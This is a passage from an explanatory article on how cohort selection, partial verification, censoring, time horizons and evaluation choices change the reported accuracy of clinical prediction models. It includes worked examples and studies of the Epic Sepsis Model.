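| Everyone in the hospital | 86% | 87% | 42 |
| Community, minus half of the unclear patients | 65% | 97% | 61 |
| Advanced cases and healthy controls only | 95% | 98% | 931 |

No real clinic sees only the patients in the last row. In the third row, researchers have left out half the early cases and half the people with similar diseases, perhaps because experts could not agree on a diagnosis. The test makes most of its errors in these borderline patients, so it looks more accurate without them.

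Leaving out patients with unreadable results has a similar effect. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries, where calcium deposits can make part of an artery impossible to assess. Counting unreadable results as errors gave an AUROC of 0.93, while other methods, including dropping those results, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

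Researchers can also miss patients who are hard to diagnose if they don't enrol every eligible patient in turn. One study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found that emergency doctors' ultrasound scans had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89% for blood clots in the leg. Studies that enrolled patients less systematically reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%.

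Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured such effects across 184 studies of 218 tests. Case-control designs, which recruit cases and controls separately, overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. For a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, tripling that ratio would raise both to about 87%. A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses found odds ratios about 50% higher in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively. Only five of its studies compared severe cases with healthy controls. Their odds ratios were 4.9 times as high on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

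Some reviews do not find the expected inflation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* reports a pooled odds ratio of 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, dropping four studies with separate control groups made little difference. Both reviews compare small sets of studies that may differ in other ways, so they don't show that using healthy controls never inflates accuracy. The size of the effect clearly varies, so dividing a single study's odds ratio by three is not a reliable correction.

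### Matching away a predictor

Researchers often match each case with controls of the same age or sex. This helps when they want to know whether something else causes the disease, but in a prediction study it removes a useful predictor.

In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Reps, Ryan and colleagues used American insurance claims to rebuild two published case-control models, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes. They also built a cohort model for each disease by following patients for up to three years after a medical visit. They then tested all four models on millions of later visits, to imitate how doctors would use them.

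| Model | AUROC in its own test data | AUROC at later visits | Average predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, case-control | 0.657 | 0.560 | 24.0% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, cohort | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, case-control | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes, cohort | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The dementia study matched four controls to each case by age and sex. Age therefore could not distinguish cases from controls, and the model left it out, which caused most of the gap between the two dementia models. Among patients aged 60 to 64, the AUROCs were 0.671 and 0.720, and among those aged 85 to 89 they were almost equal. The predicted risks averaged 24% because about a quarter of the patients in the case-control data had dementia.

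The diabetes study matched on location and enrolment time instead, so its case-control model could still use age. This model scored much higher than the cohort model when each was tested on its own test data (0.833 against 0.742), but the two ranked patients at later visits about equally well. The case-control model's score fell by 0.100 at the later visits. The passage of time probably explains little of that fall, because the cohort model lost only 0.015. One likely contributor is that the case-control model could use records from up to the day before diagnosis, including sugar in the urine, which may be a sign of diabetes the patient already has.

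### Repairing the estimate with sampling weights

If researchers draw their sample from a cohort in which they have listed every member, they can undo the selection. In a nested case-control study, they take all the cases and, for each one, pick one or more controls from the people who were still free of the outcome at that time. This saves money when a predictor, such as a genetic test, is expensive. Each person then counts in proportion to

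w = 1 / P(person is in the sample)

Cases have a weight of 1 because the study includes all of them. Controls have larger weights, since each represents several people who were not picked. People with longer follow-up have more chances to be picked as controls, so their weights are smaller. The probability that the study picks person i is

pᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ [1 − m / (nⱼ − 1)]

where the product covers every case j for whom person i could have been a control, m is the number of controls per case, and nⱼ is the number of eligible people at the time of that case, including the case.

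Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested the method on BOADICEA, which predicts breast cancer from genetic and other risk factors. Their full cohort had 4,377 women in Rotterdam, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. They drew 100 nested samples, each with all 163 cases and 163 controls.

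| | Full cohort | Samples, unweighted | Samples, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.69 | 18.38 | 1.68 |
| c-statistic | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The unweighted ratio of 18.38 is mostly an artefact of sampling, because half of the women in each sample had cancer, while the model predicted an average risk of just under 3%. The weighted ratio shows that the model did predict too few cancers.

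The unweighted c-statistic was too low, so sampling by outcome does not always make a model look more accurate. Picking controls who were still at risk when each case occurred weakens the association between the outcome and any predictor related to follow-up time. This error is harder to notice than the one that produced 18.38, because 0.61 is a believable value. The bias was larger in samples that matched controls to cases on the model's non-genetic risk estimate. In those samples, adding genetic data seemed to improve the c-statistic by 4%, compared with 10% in the full cohort.

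As with reweighting for case mix, weights cannot represent people who had no chance of entering the study, such as people with a similar disease when all the controls are healthy volunteers. Researchers also need to know each person's chance of selection. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016), in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies*, note that a case-control study that isn't nested in a cohort generally can't provide absolute risks. They discuss a proposal to estimate these risks for a lung cancer model by using population data from Montreal to give each control a weight based on age and sex.

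Some earlier studies found that weighted results were still biased after very fine matching, even when patients' chances of being selected were known. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues did not find this bias, but they matched on only three or six categories.

### When only some patients get the confirming test

A study may include every eligible patient and still not find out which of them have the disease. The confirming test may be invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly order it for patients who have already tested positive on a simpler test. Analysing only the patients who had the confirming test causes partial verification bias.

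Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Everyone who tests positive gets a confirming test, but only a random 10% of those who test negative do.

| | All patients: disease | All patients: no disease | Confirmed: disease | Confirmed: no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Test negative | 40 | 810 | 4 | 81 |

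Among the confirmed patients, sensitivity appears to be 60/64, or 94%, because 36 of the 40 missed cases are left out. Specificity appears to be 81/171, or 47%, because most of the true negatives are left out too. PPV stays at 60/150, or 40%, because every positive patient got the confirming test. NPV stays at 95% because the confirmed negative patients are typical of all negative patients.

To correct the figures, we divide each count by the share of such patients who got the confirming test. The positive patients count once and the negative patients ten times:

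sensitivity = 60 / (60 + 4/0.1) = 60/100 = 60%

specificity = (81/0.1) / (81/0.1 + 90) = 810/900 = 90%

Because the test has only one cut-off, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Partial verification therefore lowers the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.71 while making sensitivity look excellent. The diagnostic odds ratio is 13.5 both before and after correction, so a meta-analysis that uses odds ratios could miss this bias completely.

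The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those with the disease were no more likely to get the confirming test than those without it. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes a weaker assumption, called missing at random, in which the decision to give the confirming test may also depend on other recorded characteristics. Researchers can then calculate separate weights for, for example, patients with and without chest pain.

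Suppose instead that doctors notice worrying signs that nobody records. They still confirm 85 negative patients, but these include 8 of the 40 missed cases instead of 4. The same weights would count those 8 as 80 and give a sensitivity of 60/140, or 43%. This is far below the true sensitivity of 60%, while the uncorrected figure of 88% is far above it.

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) studied the same design for algorithms that search medical records for a diagnosis. Reviewers read the charts of all flagged patients and of a random sample of unflagged ones. In 162 simulated scenarios, analysing only the reviewed charts overestimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38. Weighting removed almost all of this bias. When reviewers were slightly more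 likely to read the charts of patients who had the outcome, the sensitivity estimate was too low, as in the example with unrecorded signs.

A corrected estimate can still be very imprecise. Tang and colleagues also tested an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence, using 2,503 patients whose true status within three years was known. The algorithm's sensitivity was 63%, but when they repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged charts, 95% of the sensitivity estimates fell between about 45% and 87%. Each sampled chart represented about 19 patients, so finding one more or one fewer missed recurrence changed the estimate considerably.

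### When tested patients teach a model the wrong lesson

Selective testing can also affect how a model learns. Some diseases do not show up in the data the model uses. For example, a heart attack or unstable angina can occur with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, 1,000 have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Each half includes 100 patients whose heart disease the ECG can't detect, and the abnormal half has another 200 whose disease it can detect. Doctors order the definitive test for 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they have the disease. When the ECG is normal, doctors order the definitive test mainly because of other signs, so they test 80 of the 100 patients with heart disease and only 45 of the other 900.

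| Share with heart disease | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10% | 30% |
| Tested patients | 64% | 30% |
| Untested patients | 2% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk. That is true among those patients, and the model's AUROC would be 0.58 for them, but in the untested patients it would be 0.24, much worse than guessing.

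Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe this mechanism and report a similar pattern in emergency patients. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. The models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Their AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 in catheterized patients and 0.381 to 0.478 in untested ones.

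The two ranges are not directly comparable because nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries. Their outcome was instead a major cardiac event within 30 days, which can have other causes. But the ECG did contain useful information about these patients. Models trained in a Chinese cohort on types of heart attack that are usually visible on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 in the untested group. A model trained in the same cohort on unstable angina, which is often invisible on an ECG, had an AUROC of only 0.310. This contrast suggests that the outcome used for training mattered, although the unusually low AUROC could partly reflect the use of 30-day cardiac events as a substitute outcome.

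### Outcomes that doctors look for harder in some patients

Doctors are more likely to test people they consider at high risk. A diabetes clinic, for instance, will probably detect a larger share of its patients' kidney disease than a family practice will. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that, in British health records, diabetes raised the odds of a urine test for kidney damage within a six-month period about tenfold. Outcomes are therefore often recorded more completely in a targeted cohort than in the general population.

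Suppose a model's probabilities are right in the general population from the earlier examples, but doctors diagnose only a random half of the 51 cases and researchers count the rest as non-cases. The ratio of observed to expected cases falls to 0.5, but the AUROC barely changes, from 0.779 to 0.772. The same model would seem far better calibrated in a clinic where doctors find every case.

Now suppose that diagnosis depends on risk, and doctors find all 20 high-risk cases, 9 of the 15 medium-risk cases and 4 of the 16 low-risk cases. The apparent AUROC rises to 0.891 because it reflects how well the model predicts whom doctors will test as well as who is ill. Uneven recording can thus make the model look either more or less accurate in the general population than in a closely monitored cohort.

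Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues try to correct for this with a hidden Markov model, which treats each patient's true disease stage (none, early or late) as unknown except when a test reveals it. The method uses testing rates and the stage at diagnosis to estimate how many patients doctors would have diagnosed if they had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group. This improved the observed-to-expected ratio from 1.34 to 1.02 for the under-tested group in simulations, and from 1.55 to 1.01 for people without diabetes in the kidney data.

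The simulations are better evidence than the kidney data, because nobody knows how many diagnoses extra testing would have produced among the kidney patients. The method assumes that tests are never wrong and that the disease progresses from early to late at the same rate in both groups. When the researchers broke such assumptions, the method estimated some quantities less accurately, but its predictions were still better calibrated than an uncorrected model's.

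### Predictors that doctors measure only in some patients

Predictors can be missing for the same reasons as outcomes. If researchers exclude everyone with incomplete data, they may unintentionally create a targeted cohort. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, examined 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors measured lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, within the first 24 hours in 50.6% of them. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others.

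If doctors decide whether to measure lactate using only predictors that are already in the model, only the case mix changes, and a calibrated model stays calibrated. The predictions become biased when doctors also respond to signs of illness that the model doesn't include. In Delord's simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, the average predicted risk had almost no error under the first kind of selection but was off by about five percentage points under the second.

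The intensive care data showed both kinds. For example, 78% of patients with a lactate measurement were on a ventilator, compared with 44% of the others, and ventilation was not in the model. Delord used the measured patients to build a model that left out lactate, then applied it to the unmeasured ones. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die, about two percentage points more than actually died.

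Filling in the missing lactate values, known as imputation, did not help. Delord estimated them from the measured patients and used a model that included lactate, but the overestimate was again about two points. The measured patients were sicker in ways the model did not capture, so their data poorly predicted everyone else's lactate and risk. Delord proves that the error is the same with or without imputation if the imputation exactly reproduces the pattern in the measured patients.

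Based on this result, researchers can build a model without the incomplete predictor in patients who have that measurement, then check whether its predicted risks match the observed risks in patients who don't. If they don't match, Delord recommends recalibrating the predictions separately in each group, because a single correction for everyone can't remove errors that differ between the groups.

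## How do the moment of prediction and the time horizon change the results?

Whether a patient counts as a case can also depend on when researchers make the prediction and how long a period it covers. Someone whose kidneys fail three years after a blood test counts as a case over a five-year horizon but not over a two-year one, although the score is the same. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different accuracy just because they used different horizons or made their predictions at different moments.

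### Accuracy at a fixed time

Let S be a patient's score, c the cut-off and T the time from the prediction to the outcome. At a horizon t, everyone with T ≤ t is a case and everyone with T > t is a non-case:

Se(t) = P(S ≥ c | T ≤ t)

Sp(t) = P(S < c | T > t)

PPV(t) = P(T ≤ t | S ≥ c)

AUROC(t) = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Tᵢ ≤ t, Tⱼ > t) + ½ P(Sᵢ = Sⱼ | Tᵢ ≤ t, Tⱼ > t)

In the last formula, i is a random case and j is a random non-case. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients on the day of a check-up, and researchers then follow everyone for five years.

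| | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 20 / 100 | 28 / 100 | 40 / 100 |
| Unflagged patients with the outcome | 10 / 900 | 22 / 900 | 60 / 900 |
| Prevalence | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 56% | 40% |
| Specificity | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| PPV | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| NPV | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| AUROC (flagged or not) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

PPV can't fall as the horizon lengthens, because the flagged patients stay the same and the number who have had the outcome can only grow. NPV can't rise, for the same reason. Sensitivity and AUROC can rise or fall. They fall in this example because the model did not flag most of the people who had the outcome later. Between one year and five, PPV doubles and AUROC drops sharply, so a reader who saw only one of them would think the model had become either much better or much worse.

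A model of kidney disease shows the same pattern. Ferguson, Ravani and colleagues (2022), in *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, used age, sex and laboratory tests to predict kidney failure or a 40% loss of the kidneys' filtering capacity. They built the model in the Canadian province of Manitoba and tested it on 107,097 people in Alberta. In Alberta the AUROC was 0.87 at one and two years, 0.86 at three, 0.85 at four and 0.84 at five. Flagging the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk gave these results:

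| Alberta, top tenth flagged | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65% | 50% |
| Specificity | 91% | 92% |
| PPV | 11% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The flagged tenth may differ slightly between the columns, since the model calculates a separate risk for each horizon. The small fall in AUROC is unsurprising, because today's blood test is less useful for predicting kidney function in five years, when the patient will be older and may have changed treatment or developed another illness.

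### Patients who leave before the end

Some patients move away or change doctors before the horizon, so nobody knows whether they had the outcome. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose a model flags 200 patients and 20 of them have the outcome in the first year. Half of the other 180 then move away, and 9 of the 90 who remain have the outcome in the second year.

Counting the people who moved as non-cases gives a two-year PPV of 29/200, or 14.5%, which is too low. Leaving them out gives 29/110, or 26%, which is too high, because it drops only people who had stayed well for a year. The usual solution is to let each person who stayed also represent someone who left:

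w = 1 / G(T) for patients who had the outcome by time t

w = 1 / G(t) for patients followed to time t without it

w = 0 for patients lost before time t

G(u) is the probability that a patient is still under observation at time u. In the example, G(u) is 1 during the first year and ½ during the second, so each of the 9 second-year cases counts twice and the PPV is (20 + 18)/200, or 19%. For the AUROC, researchers weight each pair of patients as they do when reweighting for case mix.

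This weighting works only if the people who left had the same later risk as similar people who stayed. If a specialist clinic discharges patients who recover, those who remain are sicker and the weighted PPV is too high. A family practice may lose patients mainly because they move house, which has less to do with their health. The same weighting could therefore bias the PPV in the targeted cohort but not in the general population.

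### Deaths from other causes

Death differs from moving away because a patient who dies can no longer have kidney failure. Suppose a model flags 100 elderly patients. In the first year, 20 have kidney failure and 40 die of something else. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 40 have kidney failure, so the two-year PPV is 30%. If researchers treat the deaths as censoring, each of the remaining 40 counts twice in the second year, to stand in for a patient who died, and the PPV comes out as (20 + 20)/100, or 40%.

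The 30% is the share of flagged patients who will actually need treatment for kidney failure. The 40% belongs to an imaginary world in which nobody dies of anything else, and it relies on the untestable assumption that those who died would have had the same later risk as the survivors. Ferguson and colleagues ended follow-up at death and used a method for censored data, so their predictions probably correspond to the 40% rather than the 30%. The difference would be larger in a geriatric clinic than in the Alberta cohort, where the mean age was 55.5. (Livingstone and colleagues' cardiovascular model, CRISK, takes these competing deaths into account.)

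Researchers also have to decide how to count people who die before time t without having the outcome when they calculate the AUROC. They can count them as non-cases, or compare cases only with people who were alive and free of the outcome at time t. If the score rises with age, people who died will tend to have high scores, and counting them as non-cases will lower the AUROC. The effect is greatest in frail cohorts, so the choice can create or remove a gap in AUROC between a targeted group and everyone else.

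### When the clock starts

The index date is the day on which follow-up begins, and the model should use only what doctors knew by then. Ferguson and colleagues set it at the last kidney test in a six-month window, but they accepted other laboratory results from up to a year before or after that date. Some predictors could therefore have been measured after follow-up began, in patients who were already getting worse, which would make the one-year figure hard to trust. When the team repeated the test in Alberta using only results from the year before the index date, the AUROC was still 0.87 at one year and 0.84 at five years.

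In a general population, the index date is often arbitrary, such as the day someone had a routine check-up or joined a database. In a targeted cohort, it is usually the day of a referral or a symptom. For example, people who go to an emergency department with chest pain may already be ill, so many of the outcomes happen within hours or days, when the signs are strongest.

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 for cases that occur within six months and 0.70 for later ones, and non-cases have the same distribution of scores in every population. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the share of cases of each kind. It is 0.74 in a general population where 20% of cases are early, and 0.86 in a referred cohort where 80% are. The AUROC is higher in the referred cohort because more of its cases are early, even though the model predicts each kind of case equally well in both groups.

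### Scores that keep changing

Many hospital warning systems try to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospital warning systems recalculate a patient's risk many times a day, so there is no single moment of prediction, and researchers must choose which scores to test. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three common choices.

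Take a patient whose sepsis begins 20 hours after admission. The model gave a risk of 40% at hour 5, its highest score for this patient, and 12% at hour 14.

- A fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score from a set time before onset. With a six-hour horizon, this patient's score is 12%.
- A peak-score evaluation uses the highest score before onset, which is 40%.
- A continuous evaluation uses every score. With a six-hour horizon, the scores from hours 14 to 19 should be high and all the earlier ones should be low, so the 40% at hour 5 counts as a false alarm.

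The researchers trained neural networks on an American intensive care database to predict, every hour, whether sepsis would begin in the next six hours. They tested the networks without retraining on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, 4,134 of which (10.3%) involved sepsis. The AUROC in Berlin was 0.61 with the fixed-horizon evaluation, 0.67 with the continuous evaluation, and about 0.67 with the peak-score evaluation. In held-back American data, the continuous AUROC was 0.84, the fixed-horizon AUROC was slightly higher, and the peak-score AUROC was lower. Because the order of the results differed between the two datasets, no simple correction can convert one kind of AUROC into another.

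Patients without sepsis have no onset, which causes a further problem, because researchers must decide where their data should end. They can use the whole stay up to discharge (or seven days in this study). Or they can pair each such patient with a sepsis patient and stop at the hour when the sepsis patient fell ill, which is called onset matching. Matching changed the AUROCs as follows:

| Evaluation | American data | Berlin |
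|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | −0.14 | almost no change |
| Peak score | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Continuous, 6 hours | −0.06 | almost no change |

Without matching, a fixed-horizon evaluation compares patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to go home, who are usually stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. That probably explains the large drop in the American data. Using the peak score creates a different problem, because a longer stay gives a patient more chances to get a high score. If a healthy patient's score had a 2% chance of crossing the cut-off each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 38% in one day and 77% in three. Real scores from neighbouring hours are similar, so the effect is smaller, but the chance of a false alarm still rises with the length of the stay.

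Shorter horizons generally gave higher AUROCs. In the American data, the fixed-horizon AUROC reached 0.92 one hour before onset. The team also tested horizons of up to 100 hours as a check, because a model that still did well at that range would probably be detecting poor health in general. At long horizons, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 in the Berlin data but stayed higher in the American data, perhaps because the models had learned the practices of the hospital that supplied the American data.

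The researchers prefer the continuous evaluation without matching, because doctors see scores throughout a stay and don't know when sepsis will begin. Its PPV is the probability of sepsis in the next six hours if an alarm sounds now. The evaluation also shows how often false alarms would sound. With a cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the positive hours in Berlin, a patient without sepsis would set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours would cut this to about three a day.

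### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of these problems is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of Epic Systems' medical-record software. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Version 1, from 2018, is a logistic regression whose predictors include doctors' actions, such as giving antibiotics.

In 2021, Wong, Singh and colleagues tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of American health agencies. The model sent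 alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of them developed sepsis later in their stay.

Epic objected that the study had used a low cut-off, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The cut-off was 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and a low cut-off can explain a low PPV but not a low AUROC. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, also supports the Michigan figure. It pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

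Even a score calculated before sepsis begins may come too late to help. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to each of three moments.

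| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after onset | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The final PPV is almost the same as the prevalence, so an alert before treatment gave doctors practically no information. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). If so, the model was detecting suspicions that doctors already had.

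Other causes probably contributed to the fall. Less data is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from predicting earlier, and that the use of orders reflecting doctors' suspicions accounts for only part of it.

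Using peak scores may also have exaggerated the contrast. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, so over the whole stay the sepsis patients had many more chances to reach a high score. But they met the criteria after a median of only 5 hours, so in the second row they had far fewer chances than the others. Onset matching would have reduced this problem. The finding that version 1 gave little early warning is still convincing, but the model's AUROC is less certain than the narrow confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.48 suggests.

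### One set of alerts, two values of PPV

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The model sent alerts in 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point during the stay in 2,253 of those visits, but it began within six hours after the alert in only 550.

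| | Within 6 hours of the alert | Any time during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with sepsis / all alerts | 550 / 7,183 | 2,253 / 7,183 |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| Specificity | 95.3% | 96.5% |

The longer horizon explains only part of the fourfold rise in PPV. The second column also counts alerts that came after sepsis had begun, as about half of the 2,253 did. Those late alerts aren't predictions, so 31.4% greatly overstates how often the model gave a useful warning.

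The six-hour sensitivity is also hard to interpret. It is 550/(550 + 3,180), where 3,180 is the number of sepsis cases without an alert, whenever they began. The denominator leaves out the other 1,703 sepsis cases with an alert because Ostermayer and colleagues counted them as non-cases. Only 10% of all 5,433 patients with sepsis had an alert in the six hours before onset. The team's separate analysis of timing gives 1,126 such patients instead of 550, and they don't explain the discrepancy. With the larger number, the six-hour PPV would be 16%, twice as high but still only half of 31.4%.

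### The current version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still had version 1. They tested the retrained version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each system, they chose the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases when each visit counted once. Using the same cut-off, they then judged every score separately at three time horizons.

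| AUROC (PPV) | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per visit | 0.82 (13%) | 0.85 (26%) | 0.90 (25%) | 0.92 (20%) |
| Every score, 4 hours | 0.75 (2%) | 0.82 (2%) | 0.86 (4%) | 0.86 (2%) |
| Every score, 12 hours | 0.75 (3%) | 0.81 (4%) | 0.84 (5%) | 0.85 (5%) |
| Every score, rest of stay | 0.72 (13%) | 0.79 (26%) | 0.76 (14%) | 0.83 (24%) |

As in the kidney study, a longer horizon raised the PPV and lowered the AUROC. At Emory, the PPV more than tripled from the second row to the last, while the AUROC fell by 0.10. Comparing Emory's 0.90 per visit with Michigan's 0.75 per score would also greatly exaggerate the gap between the two hospitals.

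Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in when sepsis began and in how many early cases each hospital excluded. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% in Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding infections that patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Following this advice excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan.

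Version 2 had a higher AUROC than version 1 at all four sites, and it did much better before clinicians had acted. When the team counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC per visit was still 0.80 to 0.90. So the poor result that Kamran and colleagues found before treatment does not apply to the current model. But the new study defined sepsis as requiring both a culture and antibiotics, so every case was one that doctors eventually recognised. The study can't show whether version 2 finds sepsis that they would have missed.

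In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained version 2 of the sepsis model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham while doctors could not see the scores. They applied three official definitions of sepsis, each with its own rule for when sepsis begins.

| Definition | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC per visit |
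|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

A later onset gives the model more time to collect data and more chances to reach a high score, which may explain part of this pattern. But the definitions also select different patients, so the pattern cannot be attributed to timing alone. When the model predicted Sepsis-3 eight hours ahead, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to the narrower case mix on the wards and in intensive care.

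They found no loss of accuracy for Sepsis-3 before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. Before the first lactate test, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while a measure of precision that usually rises with prevalence increased from 0.24 to 0.38. The restriction may have left a smaller group with more sepsis and more similar risks. If so, some of the drop in AUROC would also be an effect of case mix.

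The least favourable evaluation of version 2 comes from three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays in two ways. First, for each patient, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was no sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. Then, at each hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

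Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy. It ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off more than eight hours before onset, and patients without sepsis had few chances to cause one because their median stay was only 4.7 hours. But the hourly method may understate the model's accuracy. It compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay and starts two hours after arrival. Sepsis and alerts were both most common early on, so an AUROC that pooled scores from different hours would also rise if the model gave higher scores at the riskiest times. That may be one reason the figure of 0.62 is so far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for single scores at 4 and 12 hours, and retraining may be another.

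When the Boston team silenced the model's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

### What two cohorts must share

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model works better in referred patients than in the general population at a fixed time. A fair comparison needs the same version of the model in both cohorts and the same rules for the following choices:

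- The clock should start at an equivalent point in care, and the model should use only information from before that point. If clinicians have already ordered tests or treatment in one cohort, the other should be at the same stage.
- The horizon should be the same, and no longer than the follow-up available in both cohorts. A two-year AUROC from a clinic says little next to a five-year AUROC from a registry.
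- The definition of the outcome and the rule for dating its onset should match.
- Researchers should treat deaths and losses to follow-up in the same way, and report how common they were in each cohort.
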